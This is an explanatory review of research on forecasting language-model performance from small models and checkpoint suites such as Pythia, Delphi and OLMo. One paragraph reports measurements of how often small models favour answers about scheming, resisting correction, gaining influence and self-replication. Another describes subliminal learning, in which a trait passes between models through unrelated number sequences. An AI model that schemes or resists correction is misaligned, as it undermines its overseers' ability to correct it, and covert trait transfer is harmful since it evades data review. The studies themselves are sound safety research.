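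The result is promising, but it was obtained after the largest model's score could be measured, and it required extra training. The average error over nine choices of small models was 3.3 points with several random seeds at most budgets, but 10.2 points with only Marin's original seeds. The method also replaces a pool of outside models with a single teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which must use the same tokenizer as Delphi.

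### The OLMo ladder

Ai2 built its ladder to forecast scores using only the ladder's own models. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The 16 ladder runs used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs in total, which is just under 1% of the two targets' combined compute, or 3.2% of the smaller target's.

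For the first step, they fitted Hoffmann's formula to the bits per byte of the correct answers, separately for each benchmark. They used N and D rather than compute alone because both target models are heavily overtrained. For the second step, they fitted a sigmoid relating bits per byte to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints. They added an artificial point at zero bits per byte and 100% accuracy to keep the curve sensible on benchmarks where the small models had barely begun to improve.

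| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

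The average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B. The forecasts were within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks, but 8 to 11 points too low on ARC, a set of school science questions. Both steps contributed to the misses on ARC-Challenge. For the 7B model, the sigmoid's prediction was about 5 points too low even with the actual bits per byte, and the error in the predicted bits per byte added nearly 6 more. On Social IQa, the errors from the two steps had opposite signs and mostly cancelled, so the accuracy of that forecast was partly luck.

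Bhagia and colleagues found that scores on the badly predicted benchmarks tend to vary more between neighbouring checkpoints. The forecasts for the two targets depend on the same 16 small runs, and on each of the eight benchmarks both missed in the same direction, so the targets aren't independent tests.

Errors shared by two models' forecasts do less harm when a developer only wants to compare the models. The ladder's forecasts of the gains from 7B to 13B were off by 0.8 points on average, while its forecasts of the scores themselves were off by about 4. A forecast of no gain would have been off by 1.75 points, so the ladder did add information.

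Averaging over benchmarks also helps, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) combines separate two-step fits for 17 tasks into a forecast of CORE, an average over a larger set of tasks. For a held-out model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, the forecast was 0.3837 and the measured value was 0.3865. Averaging the ladder's forecasts for the 7B model across benchmarks gives a score 2.7 points too low, an error only slightly smaller than the typical error on one benchmark.

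The ladder's MMLU forecast is also for a different score from the one developers usually advertise. Bhagia and colleagues computed the bits per byte of each option's text, without showing the models the list of options, and counted the option with the lowest value as the model's choice. In the usual format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter, which models can't do reliably until they have several billion parameters.

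Held and colleagues measured how this choice affects results on MMLU. When models continued the question with an answer's text, scale explained 68% of the variation in the continuous measure, and the best accuracy was 57.7%. When they answered with a letter, the best accuracy rose to 82.0%, but scale explained only 28% of the variation. Showing the options and scoring each letter together with its text nearly matched the better result on both measures, with 61% of the variation explained and a best accuracy of 81.3%. Forecasters should therefore choose the prompt format before fitting anything.

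### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate measure does more harm than good, because errors from the two steps compound. They work at Apple, and trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. For models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they propose a single formula:

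−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. If Q were 5% at 10^20 FLOPs and 20% at 10^21, the formula would give 42% at 10^22 and 63% at 10^23. The formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants per benchmark. A version with separate terms for N and D covers other ratios of tokens to parameters.

They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and tested it on larger ones. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. On their own runs, the direct formula also extrapolated better than the two-step method.

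The 2.0-point error is smaller than the OLMo ladder's 4, but Apple's test was much easier. Apple's largest held-out runs used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the runs in the fit, while Ai2's targets used about 80 and 200 times as much as the ladder's largest run. These figures don't show which method would do better when extrapolating as far as Ai2 did.

The direct method also needs small models that already score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above chance because such scores were too noisy. Under that rule, Delphi would have no usable GSM8K results below 10^22 FLOPs. Apple's training mix was 10% mathematical reasoning, which probably helped its small models score above chance with less compute.

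The criticism of the two-step method is strongest for code and open-ended answers. A correct program can look nothing like the reference solution, so the probability a model assigns to that solution may not predict whether the model's own program will work. If small models score 10% or 20% on a benchmark, a developer has good reason to try the direct formula first. If they all score zero, a continuous measure or some form of help is unavoidable.

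### Ranking datasets with small models

Developers often need to know which of several datasets will produce the best model more than they need its exact score. Ai2 built DataDecide to study this question. The suite covers 25 text corpora that differ in sources, filtering and deduplication. For each corpus, Ai2 trained models at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds.

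The suite's 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Its main measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the corpus that looks better with small models is also better at 1 billion parameters. Guessing would get half the pairs right. Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models got about 80% right. At DataDecide's fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a 150-million-parameter model takes about 2% as much compute to train as a 1-billion-parameter one.

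Ai2 tried eight versions of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. Extrapolating a curve adds fitting error, which can easily exceed the difference between two similar corpora. Ranking at one size misleads only if the corpus that is better at small scale becomes worse at larger scale. Over this range, such reversals seem rare enough that ignoring them does less harm than trying to predict them.

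Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer, helped much more. Results from small models then correctly predicted over 80% of pairs on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, with 0.01% of the target's compute. That is about the compute used to train one 10-million-parameter model, which is far too weak to answer the questions.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) combines several statistics of a model's next-token predictions, such as its uncertainty and how often the right token is among its top few predictions. On DataDecide models of 4 to 90 million parameters, the best combination matched rankings based on benchmark accuracy with roughly 10,000 times less compute.

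Many of the 60 wrong pairs behind the 20% error rate are probably nearly tied, so the wrong choice does little harm. A more serious limit is that DataDecide stops at 1 billion parameters, while a developer who plans to train a model with 100 billion needs the ranking at that size.

### Which gaps close with scale

An average score can also rise while performance on one subject or for one group of users falls further behind. Held and colleagues used Marin's 2025 IsoFLOP models to measure this. They divide the error on one kind of text by the error on a reference text and fit a power law to the ratio:

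G(C) = γC^Δβ

Here γ reflects the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If Δβ is negative, the text that started behind is catching up.

On MMLU, the gaps between subjects mostly closed. The table shows how much worse the models did on each group of subjects than on STEM at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs.

| Training data | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
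|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29%, then 5% or less | 16%, then 5% or less | 19%, then 5% or less |
| DCLM | 21%, then 12% | 8%, then 2% | 4%, then none |
| Nemotron-CC | 21%, then 4% | 9%, then none | 8%, then none |

The formula can't hold far beyond this range. If the humanities gap on the Common Pile shrank from 29% to 5%, the same power law would put the humanities about 15% ahead at 10^22 FLOPs. The ratio more likely levels off, because each kind of text has its own irreducible loss, which the formula leaves out.

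The models improved on every variety of English, but at different rates. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with US English narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canadian English, hardly changed for Singaporean English, and widened by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigerian English and 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. For models trained on the Common Pile, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but at 10^20 FLOPs they were about 5% and 2% behind US English, respectively.

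Across ten varieties of English, those with more speakers online improved faster, with a correlation above 0.8 for every corpus. This is probably because they supply more of the training text, though ten varieties are too few to rule out other explanations. Increasing only the size of the model changed the gaps between varieties in much the same way. Training a model of fixed size on more tokens from the same mix left the gaps almost unchanged, so a developer who wants to help the varieties that are falling behind would probably have to add text from those regions.

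The third comparison uses 154 sets of questions from Anthropic about risky behaviour. Held and colleagues measured the average probability that a model gives to the answers that fit the behaviour. This probability rose with compute on questions about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. On questions about scheming and resisting correction, it stayed flat or fell, changing by −0.39 to +0.02 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

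Held and colleagues conclude that scale alone strengthens the risks tied to capability but not the adversarial ones. Their evidence covers only small models without later training, and it measures only the probability the models assign to statements, which may differ from what a model would do. A flat trend up to 10^20 FLOPs is also weak evidence about larger models, since Delphi's GSM8K accuracy stayed flat for another two orders of magnitude before it rose. Probabilities should show a change sooner than accuracy would, but a model's answer to a question about its own shutdown can't mean much until the model can understand the question.

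## What checkpoints show about learning during training

Comparing finished models shows how abilities change with size and compute, but not when a model learns them. With checkpoints and a known data order, researchers can find out when a model learned something and which text it had trained on by then. Since Pythia's data order is the same at every size, they can also check whether larger models learn the same thing sooner.

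Checkpoints also let researchers run experiments. A team can go back to a saved model, change the text that comes next, and train to the end again. Differences between the original finished model and the new one are then almost entirely due to the changed text. The Pythia paper includes three case studies to show what researchers could do with the suite.

### Position in the data and memorization

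Biderman and colleagues expected models to memorize more of the text seen late in training, because the models would have had less time to absorb it into their general knowledge. They tested the first 64 tokens of every training sequence, counting the passage as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

If a passage's position in the training data doesn't affect whether it is memorized, the number of memorized passages in each batch should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a constant average rate. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the counts in batches of 512 sequences matched a Poisson distribution very closely, whether or not the training data contained near-duplicates. A developer therefore can't keep a model from memorizing private text just by placing it at the start or end of training.

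The match is good evidence against a large effect of position, but a small one could go unnoticed. Suppose the average rose steadily from 4.5 memorized passages per batch at the start of training to 5.5 at the end. The variance of the counts would be 5.08, compared with 5.00 for a constant rate, and the two distributions would look almost identical on a graph.

Position in the training order does affect how well a model predicts its training text on average. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on each batch it trained on. In one experiment, high-quality data helped most when placed where this loss was lowest, some way before the end of training. How the loss varies with a batch's position depends on settings such as weight decay. The two findings are compatible because a passage that a model can reproduce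 word for word has probably appeared many times in the Pile, so the position of any one copy matters little.

### Predicting what a large model will memorize

Since a text's position in the training order seemed not to affect whether the model memorized it, Biderman and colleagues suggested putting sensitive text at the start. The developer could then test an early checkpoint and stop the run if the model had memorized the text. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether early checkpoints or smaller models give enough warning of what the final model will memorize.

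Precision is the share of passages memorized by the lower-compute model that the finished 12-billion-parameter model also memorized. Recall is the share of passages memorized by the 12-billion-parameter model that the lower-compute model also memorized. The compute column is calculated as 6ND.

| Cheaper model | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, finished | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
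| 410M, finished | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4B, finished | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9B, finished | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12B after 85 million sequences | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B after 126 million sequences | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

A developer worried about private data needs high recall, because a missed passage could leak from the finished model. If the large model would memorize 1,000 sensitive passages, a forecast from the 1.4-billion-parameter model would miss 446 of them. A checkpoint of the large model itself identifies over 90% of them only after training has used most of its compute. The forecast is much better at confirming that the large model will memorize a passage than at ruling it out.

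The team tested the checkpoints only on the first 23 million sequences, so even the earliest checkpoint had already trained on all of that text. That checkpoint still couldn't reproduce half of the passages that the finished model could. A model therefore doesn't always memorize a passage when it first trains on it. It may finish memorizing the passage when it trains on later copies, or it may get better at continuing text of that kind.

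An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, and the corrected figures changed the paper's conclusions. The test also covers only about 3% of each sequence. Running seven checkpoints over all the training data would have taken more compute than training the models.

### How often a term appears

Earlier studies had found that models answer questions more accurately when the relevant terms are common in their training data. Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to find out when this link appears during training and in which model sizes. In one test, models added or multiplied two numbers, the first from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. For each first number, the team compared average accuracy across all 50 second numbers with how often the first number had appeared in the training data up to that checkpoint. In another test, models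 answered trivia questions, and the team counted the training sequences that mentioned all the main people, places or things in a question and its answer. Both tests were few-shot, so the prompts included some solved examples.

In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data after about 65,000 steps, or 136 billion tokens. This correlation was largely absent in smaller models. On multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common 10% of numbers and the rarest 10% widened as training continued.

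The size threshold is less informative than it seems because models with under 1 billion parameters got very few answers right, even with 16 examples in the prompt, and scores near zero can't correlate with frequency. Frequency also goes together with difficulty, since common numbers such as 10 and 20 are easy to multiply by. To separate the two, a team would have to change how often a number appears in the training data and train again.

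### Changing the pronouns

Biderman and colleagues did run that kind of experiment on gender bias. They took four models trained on the deduplicated Pile, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Starting from a checkpoint, they repeated the last 21 billion tokens of each model's training, or 7% of the total, on the same text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% this way.

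WinoBias tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the pronoun that fits the stereotype for an occupation. Every retrained model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often, and the largest switched from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. Scores on CrowS-Pairs, which compares a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped version, also fell at every size, especially for the larger models. The models' general language ability barely changed.

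Text from the last 7% of training can therefore change an association the model had been learning since the start. It is less clear whether the link between jobs and genders weakened. The new text contained almost no masculine pronouns, and a model that preferred feminine pronouns everywhere would score about 50% on a balanced test and so appear unbiased. But such a preference can't explain the largest model's result, because its score went past the neutral point.

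### Which findings hold across seeds

The original Pythia suite has only one run for each size and dataset, so a finding could depend on the random seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs for each of five small models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run started from different random weights and used a different data order. The 45 new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints.

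The timing of learning hardly varied. At every size and with nearly every seed, scores began to improve around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. The amount of information about grammar and meaning inside the network mostly levelled off around step 10,000. All these runs share a batch size and a learning-rate schedule, which could help explain the similar timing. But *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds consistent phases in models with other architectures and training data.

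Individual answers were much less stable. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 63%. Models trained from different seeds can therefore have the same accuracy but get quite different questions right.

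Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had sudden jumps in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) later found that seed 3 was also unusual in which kinds of text contributed to learning at each stage. A researcher who had only that run would get a misleading picture of 410-million-parameter models.

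Van der Wal and colleagues tried to detect such failures from the weights alone. They sorted checkpoints into five states, using statistics such as the size and spread of the weights. Healthy runs passed through the states in order, while the two bad runs returned to an earlier one. The bad runs diverged from the healthy ones long before their scores fell. Among the ten 410-million-parameter runs, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy, but a high figure is easy to reach when two of the ten runs are extreme. Predictions were reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much compute.

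PolyPythias did not repeat Pythia's three case studies. It can't test the term-frequency result, which appeared only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, because all of its models are smaller. The team did not test memorization. PolyPythias' gender-bias scores varied widely between seeds, which the team attributes to unreliable tests. A small change in CrowS-Pairs after the pronoun swap is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the reversal on WinoBias is more convincing.

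Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used the same ten 410-million-parameter models to study more kinds of bias. With every seed, the overall score rose quickly early in training and then stayed fairly level. Final overall scores on CrowS-Pairs differed by at most 3.9 percentage points between seeds, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4 points. A team that compares two models on one kind of bias could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the data.

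In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. This is consistent with the pronoun experiment, in which the last 7% made a large difference. A bias score can stay level because the text keeps reinforcing the same associations, then move when the text changes. Yahia and colleagues also found that models tended to prefer the stereotypes whose words appear together unusually often in their training data. This correlation was absent at the start of training and clear from step 2,000.

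### Information that the output doesn't show

All these timings rely mainly on what a model outputs, but the output layer is still learning too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated the output layer's progress from that of the rest of the network by combining the hidden state (the network's final internal state) from one Pythia checkpoint with the output layer from another.

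For example, they took the 1-billion-parameter model after 1,000 training steps and gave it the words "The keys to the cabinet". With the model's own output layer, "is" was more probable than "are" as the next word. With the output layer from the end of training, the same hidden state made "are" more probable. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the hidden state as input, to tell whether the subject was singular or plural. In the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the probes succeeded before the model's own output layer gave the right verb the higher probability.

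Pythia's output layers changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600. PolyPythias' scores start to rise in the same period, so some of what looks like the beginning of learning may be the output layer catching up with information already in the network. To test the output layer's role, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in that layer's learning rate. With a higher rate, the output layer caught up sooner and the final loss hardly changed. The researchers trained each model only once, but the result suggests that early benchmark scores can be misleading when comparing training recipes.

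Output scores can also miss changes late in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares the 1-billion-parameter model after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Internal features that responded to particular tokens gave way to more abstract grammatical ones, even after accuracy had stopped improving.

### Passing a preference from one model to another

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also uses PolyPythias, to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait by training on another model's seemingly unrelated output. The researchers trained a "teacher" model to prefer a particular animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. They then checked whether the student gave the animal's name a higher probability than did control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

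Earlier work had suggested that teacher and student must start from the same random weights. The different seeds made it possible to test this with 160-million-parameter models:

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
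| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect doesn't require shared starting weights, but they make it much stronger. Much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies, students kept 40% to 92% of the effect. The exact shares depend on which training settings the team tried.

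The team then compared checkpoints and found that some were good teachers but weak students, and others were the reverse, so the two abilities develop separately during pretraining. The team could not have found this with only finished models.

### Continuing to train Delphi on mathematics

For a developer, the most useful thing to learn from a half-finished run is often its final loss. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* tries to predict it for the Delphi models that Marin trained further on mathematics. It fits the early part of each run's loss on mathematics text with

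L(τ) = F + A·g(τ)

where τ is the fraction of the run completed, F is the predicted final loss and A is the total drop in loss. The function g falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and the demonstration tries four shapes for it, including a logarithmic and an exponential one.

The shape matters a great deal when the run has barely started. Suppose the loss is 1.200 at the start, 1.100 after 10% of the run and 1.050 after 20%. Both of these curves pass exactly through all three points:

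| Share of run completed | Exponential curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 40% | 1.013 | 0.991 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.905 |

A measurement at 40% would help show which curve is better, but by then the developer has used twice as much compute. The demonstration lists the shape with the lowest error for each compute budget and each length of the early part. Identifying that shape requires the final losses, so a developer who had to choose before knowing them should expect larger errors.

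The demonstration also fits many runs together, with learning rate, data mix and compute as inputs. This can reduce the effect of noise, but the fit still uses only the early part of every run, so the forecast depends on the assumed shape.

*Scaling with Collapse* proposes using the loss curve shared by finished smaller runs as a reference for a larger run in progress. If the small models' losses were all 5% above their final values after 40% of training, a large model with a loss of 2.52 at that point should finish near 2.40. *Universal scaling law* (2026) supports the idea for models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. It finds that their losses at any fixed fraction of training follow a scaling law with the same compute exponent as their final losses. The method requires small runs with the same recipe as the large one, which a scaling suite provides.

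Another project, *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math*, continued training the largest Delphi model with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight solutions to each competition problem, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer. After 20 passes through the problems, the average reward had risen from about 4% to about 29%. These are scores on the training problems, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same problems repeatedly.

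## What small open models can say about frontier AI

Delphi's largest run used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Leading AI companies now use far more. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. It also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The last column of the table shows how long growth at that rate would take to close each gap.

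| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12B | 2.2 × 10^22 | 23,000 | 6.2 |
| Delphi, 25B | 10^23 | 5,000 | 5.3 |
| Marin 535B | 2.7 × 10^24 | 185 | 3.2 |

Open Athena calls the 535B run the largest open and live training run in history, but its training compute is less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. Marin's forecast for Delphi's largest run extrapolated 300-fold in compute. Extrapolating another 300-fold from that run would reach only 3 × 10^25 FLOPs.

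The frontier figures are rough because companies rarely publish their compute. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOPs, based on remarks about its cost, but the true figure could be from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. Epoch calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOPs for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". The newest models of late 2026 may well have used more compute than Grok 4.

Compute is also a poor guide to which model is better. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. Feuer reports that Marin's Snowball, before any post-training, beat Marin's older 32-billion-parameter model on the older model's launch benchmarks,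 with about a tenth of the compute. Forecasters therefore need some measure of a training recipe's quality that is separate from the amount of compute used.

### A suite as a yardstick

The usual measure of a new training recipe's improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old recipe would need to reach the new model's loss, divided by the compute used to train the new model. A scaling suite makes a good baseline because its fitted curve predicts the old recipe's loss at any compute budget, so researchers don't have to train a model with the old recipe to compare with each new one.

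For example, the dense curve used earlier for forecasting, L(C) = 1.817 + 0.215 × (10^23/C)^0.178, gives a loss of 2.032 at 10^23 FLOPs and 1.970 at 6.7 × 10^23. A new recipe that reached 1.970 with only 10^23 FLOPs would have a gain of 6.7. This measure is very sensitive to small errors in the loss. If the new model's loss were 0.01 nats higher, the gain would be 4.7, and if it were 0.01 nats lower, it would be 9.8.

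Hall reports a 6.7-fold compute gain for Marin's 129B mixture-of-experts model over the dense Delphi recipe. The model used about 10^23 FLOPs, so Delphi's recipe would need about 6.7 × 10^23 to match it. That is well past Delphi's largest run, so the estimate depends on extrapolating Delphi's scaling law as well as on measured losses.

The gain also reflects the whole recipe rather than any single change. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) take from the literature an estimate that mixture-of-experts designs alone give a twofold gain. Multiplying such separate estimates can overstate the total. When they measured several common improvements separately, the product of the gains was 21.7, but combining the improvements in one model gave a gain of only 7.9. Comparing two complete recipes, as Marin did, avoids this problem but can't show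 which change produced the gain.

### Why the realized gain was smaller

Hall also reports a speedup of 3.6 for the same model, which is what Marin actually got on Google's TPU v4 chips. The 6.7 figure is based on arithmetic alone. Dividing 3.6 by 6.7 suggests that the mixture of experts did useful arithmetic at only about 54% of the dense recipe's rate.

Wojdyla (2026) writes in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that communication, padding and inefficient low-level code reduce the savings of such models. Communication is needed because the experts are on different chips. During training, the 535B model's weights, gradients and optimizer state take 16 bytes per parameter, or almost 8 TiB, while one of Marin's Nvidia chips has 185 GiB of memory. The model state alone would fill more than 40 chips, so Marin spreads the experts out, and tokens have to be sent between chips to reach them.

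Marin's code also gives each expert a fixed number of slots for tokens. The chip wastes computation on slots left empty, and tokens beyond the limit are not processed by that expert. In the 535B run, 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts were dropped because the expert was full. Since each token is assigned to eight of the 384 experts, that is about one dropped assignment for every four tokens.

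The run reached 21.5% model FLOPs utilization, the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic rate used for calculations the model needs. At twice that rate, the same training would have taken about 40 days instead of 80. Dial says realized utilization influenced the design more than learning efficiency or inference speed did. Every week, the team asked whether another week of tuning would give a better model by December than launching immediately.

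The theoretical gain is more useful for comparing recipes over time because it doesn't depend on the chips. The realized gain should matter more to a developer with a fixed number of chips and a deadline. The realized gain can also change while the recipe stays the same, for example when engineers write better code or the team moves to new hardware, so Marin's 3.6 may not carry over to its Nvidia chips.

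### Improvements that grow with scale

The main objection to using small models to judge larger ones is that some improvements help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding generous estimates for data and tokenizers.

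They think most of the missing gain comes from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. If this trend holds up to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the switch to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency.

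The direction of this result is more convincing than the number. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Training a model of that size at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 FLOPs, so the extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 100,000 in compute. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

In their tests of smaller refinements, a transformer with older choices of activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule improved with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one. If that holds for larger models, a small suite can measure the value of such changes quite well.

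Whether a gain grows depends on the exponents of the two scaling laws. Suppose both recipes have the same irreducible loss, and the rest of the loss shrinks as 1/C^α for the old recipe and 1/C^α′ for the new one. The gain at compute C is then

gain = k × C^(α′/α − 1)

where k is a constant. With equal exponents, the gain is the same at every budget. The next table compares that case with one in which the new exponent is 10% larger. Both start from a gain of 6.7 at 10^23 FLOPs.

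| Compute (FLOPs) | Gain, equal exponents | Gain, new exponent 10% larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 × 10^20 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 2.7 × 10^24 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 6.7 | 15.7 |

A team can distinguish the two cases by training both recipes at several budgets, but not from a single comparison at 10^23 FLOPs. At 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, the two columns imply losses about 0.05 nats apart on the dense curve, roughly six times the variation between repeat runs that Dey and colleagues estimated. The runs can be small, but they need to be well tuned, because errors as big as those in Kaplan's smallest models could create a false trend or hide a real one. Comparing the recipes across budgets can also reveal gains that shrink as models grow, like the one Mlodozeniec and colleagues got from tuning each part of a network separately.

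Scaling ladders have two limits. First, they don't show how a recipe performs beyond the largest model trained. If the gain over Delphi's recipe is still 6.7 at the scale of the 535B model, matching that model with Delphi's recipe would take about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, 180 times the compute of Delphi's largest run. Nobody has trained a dense Delphi model near that size. Second, ladders can lead a team to reject useful ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could make small models worse and large ones better. A team that drops every idea that fails on its smallest models would never find such an algorithm.

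### How companies measure their own progress

The same issue matters for the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve AI algorithms faster and faster without more computing hardware. Some models of this process depend on how quickly algorithmic efficiency has grown relative to research effort. If past gains came partly from using new algorithms with ever more compute, those models would overstate what research can achieve when compute stays constant.

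Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but argues that the error is probably small. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. According to the 2025 scaling curve, the old algorithms would need 10^26 FLOPs to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×.

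To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company should also train a model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 FLOPs. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs to match that model, the gain at constant compute is only a factor of 2.5.

The size of the error depends on how much compute grows between the two measurements. If the exponent is 10% larger, as in the table, the gain rises by about 12% when compute triples and doubles when compute grows a thousandfold. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on a guess that companies compare their new algorithms with recent ones. Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle this.

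The choice of baseline can determine whether models appear to become more efficient over time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, would appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. The same series would show no efficiency growth relative to dense transformers, because they assume its advantage over dense transformers stays constant at twofold.

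Marin's comparison comes close to what Davidson recommends, because the mixture-of-experts model and Delphi's largest model used about the same compute. It shows that a small team improved its recipe severalfold without a larger compute budget. But much of the improvement came from ideas already in use elsewhere, which are easier to adopt than to discover, so the 6.7 figure is weak evidence of how fast frontier research moves.

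### What pretraining suites leave out

Pythia and Delphi cover only pretraining, but companies also train their models extensively afterwards, including with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. It also made each answer cost much more. A forecaster who looked only at pretraining would have missed this improvement.

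Feuer says that open projects have very little high-quality public data for reinforcement learning and that the open software is immature. Other new laboratories have bought closed datasets from brokers and built private training systems. Marin made over 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, and most of them got worse on at least some benchmarks. The released version came from a chain of models that combined four techniques, a process that would be hard to repeat at ten compute budgets to fit a scaling curve. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weights models of similar size.

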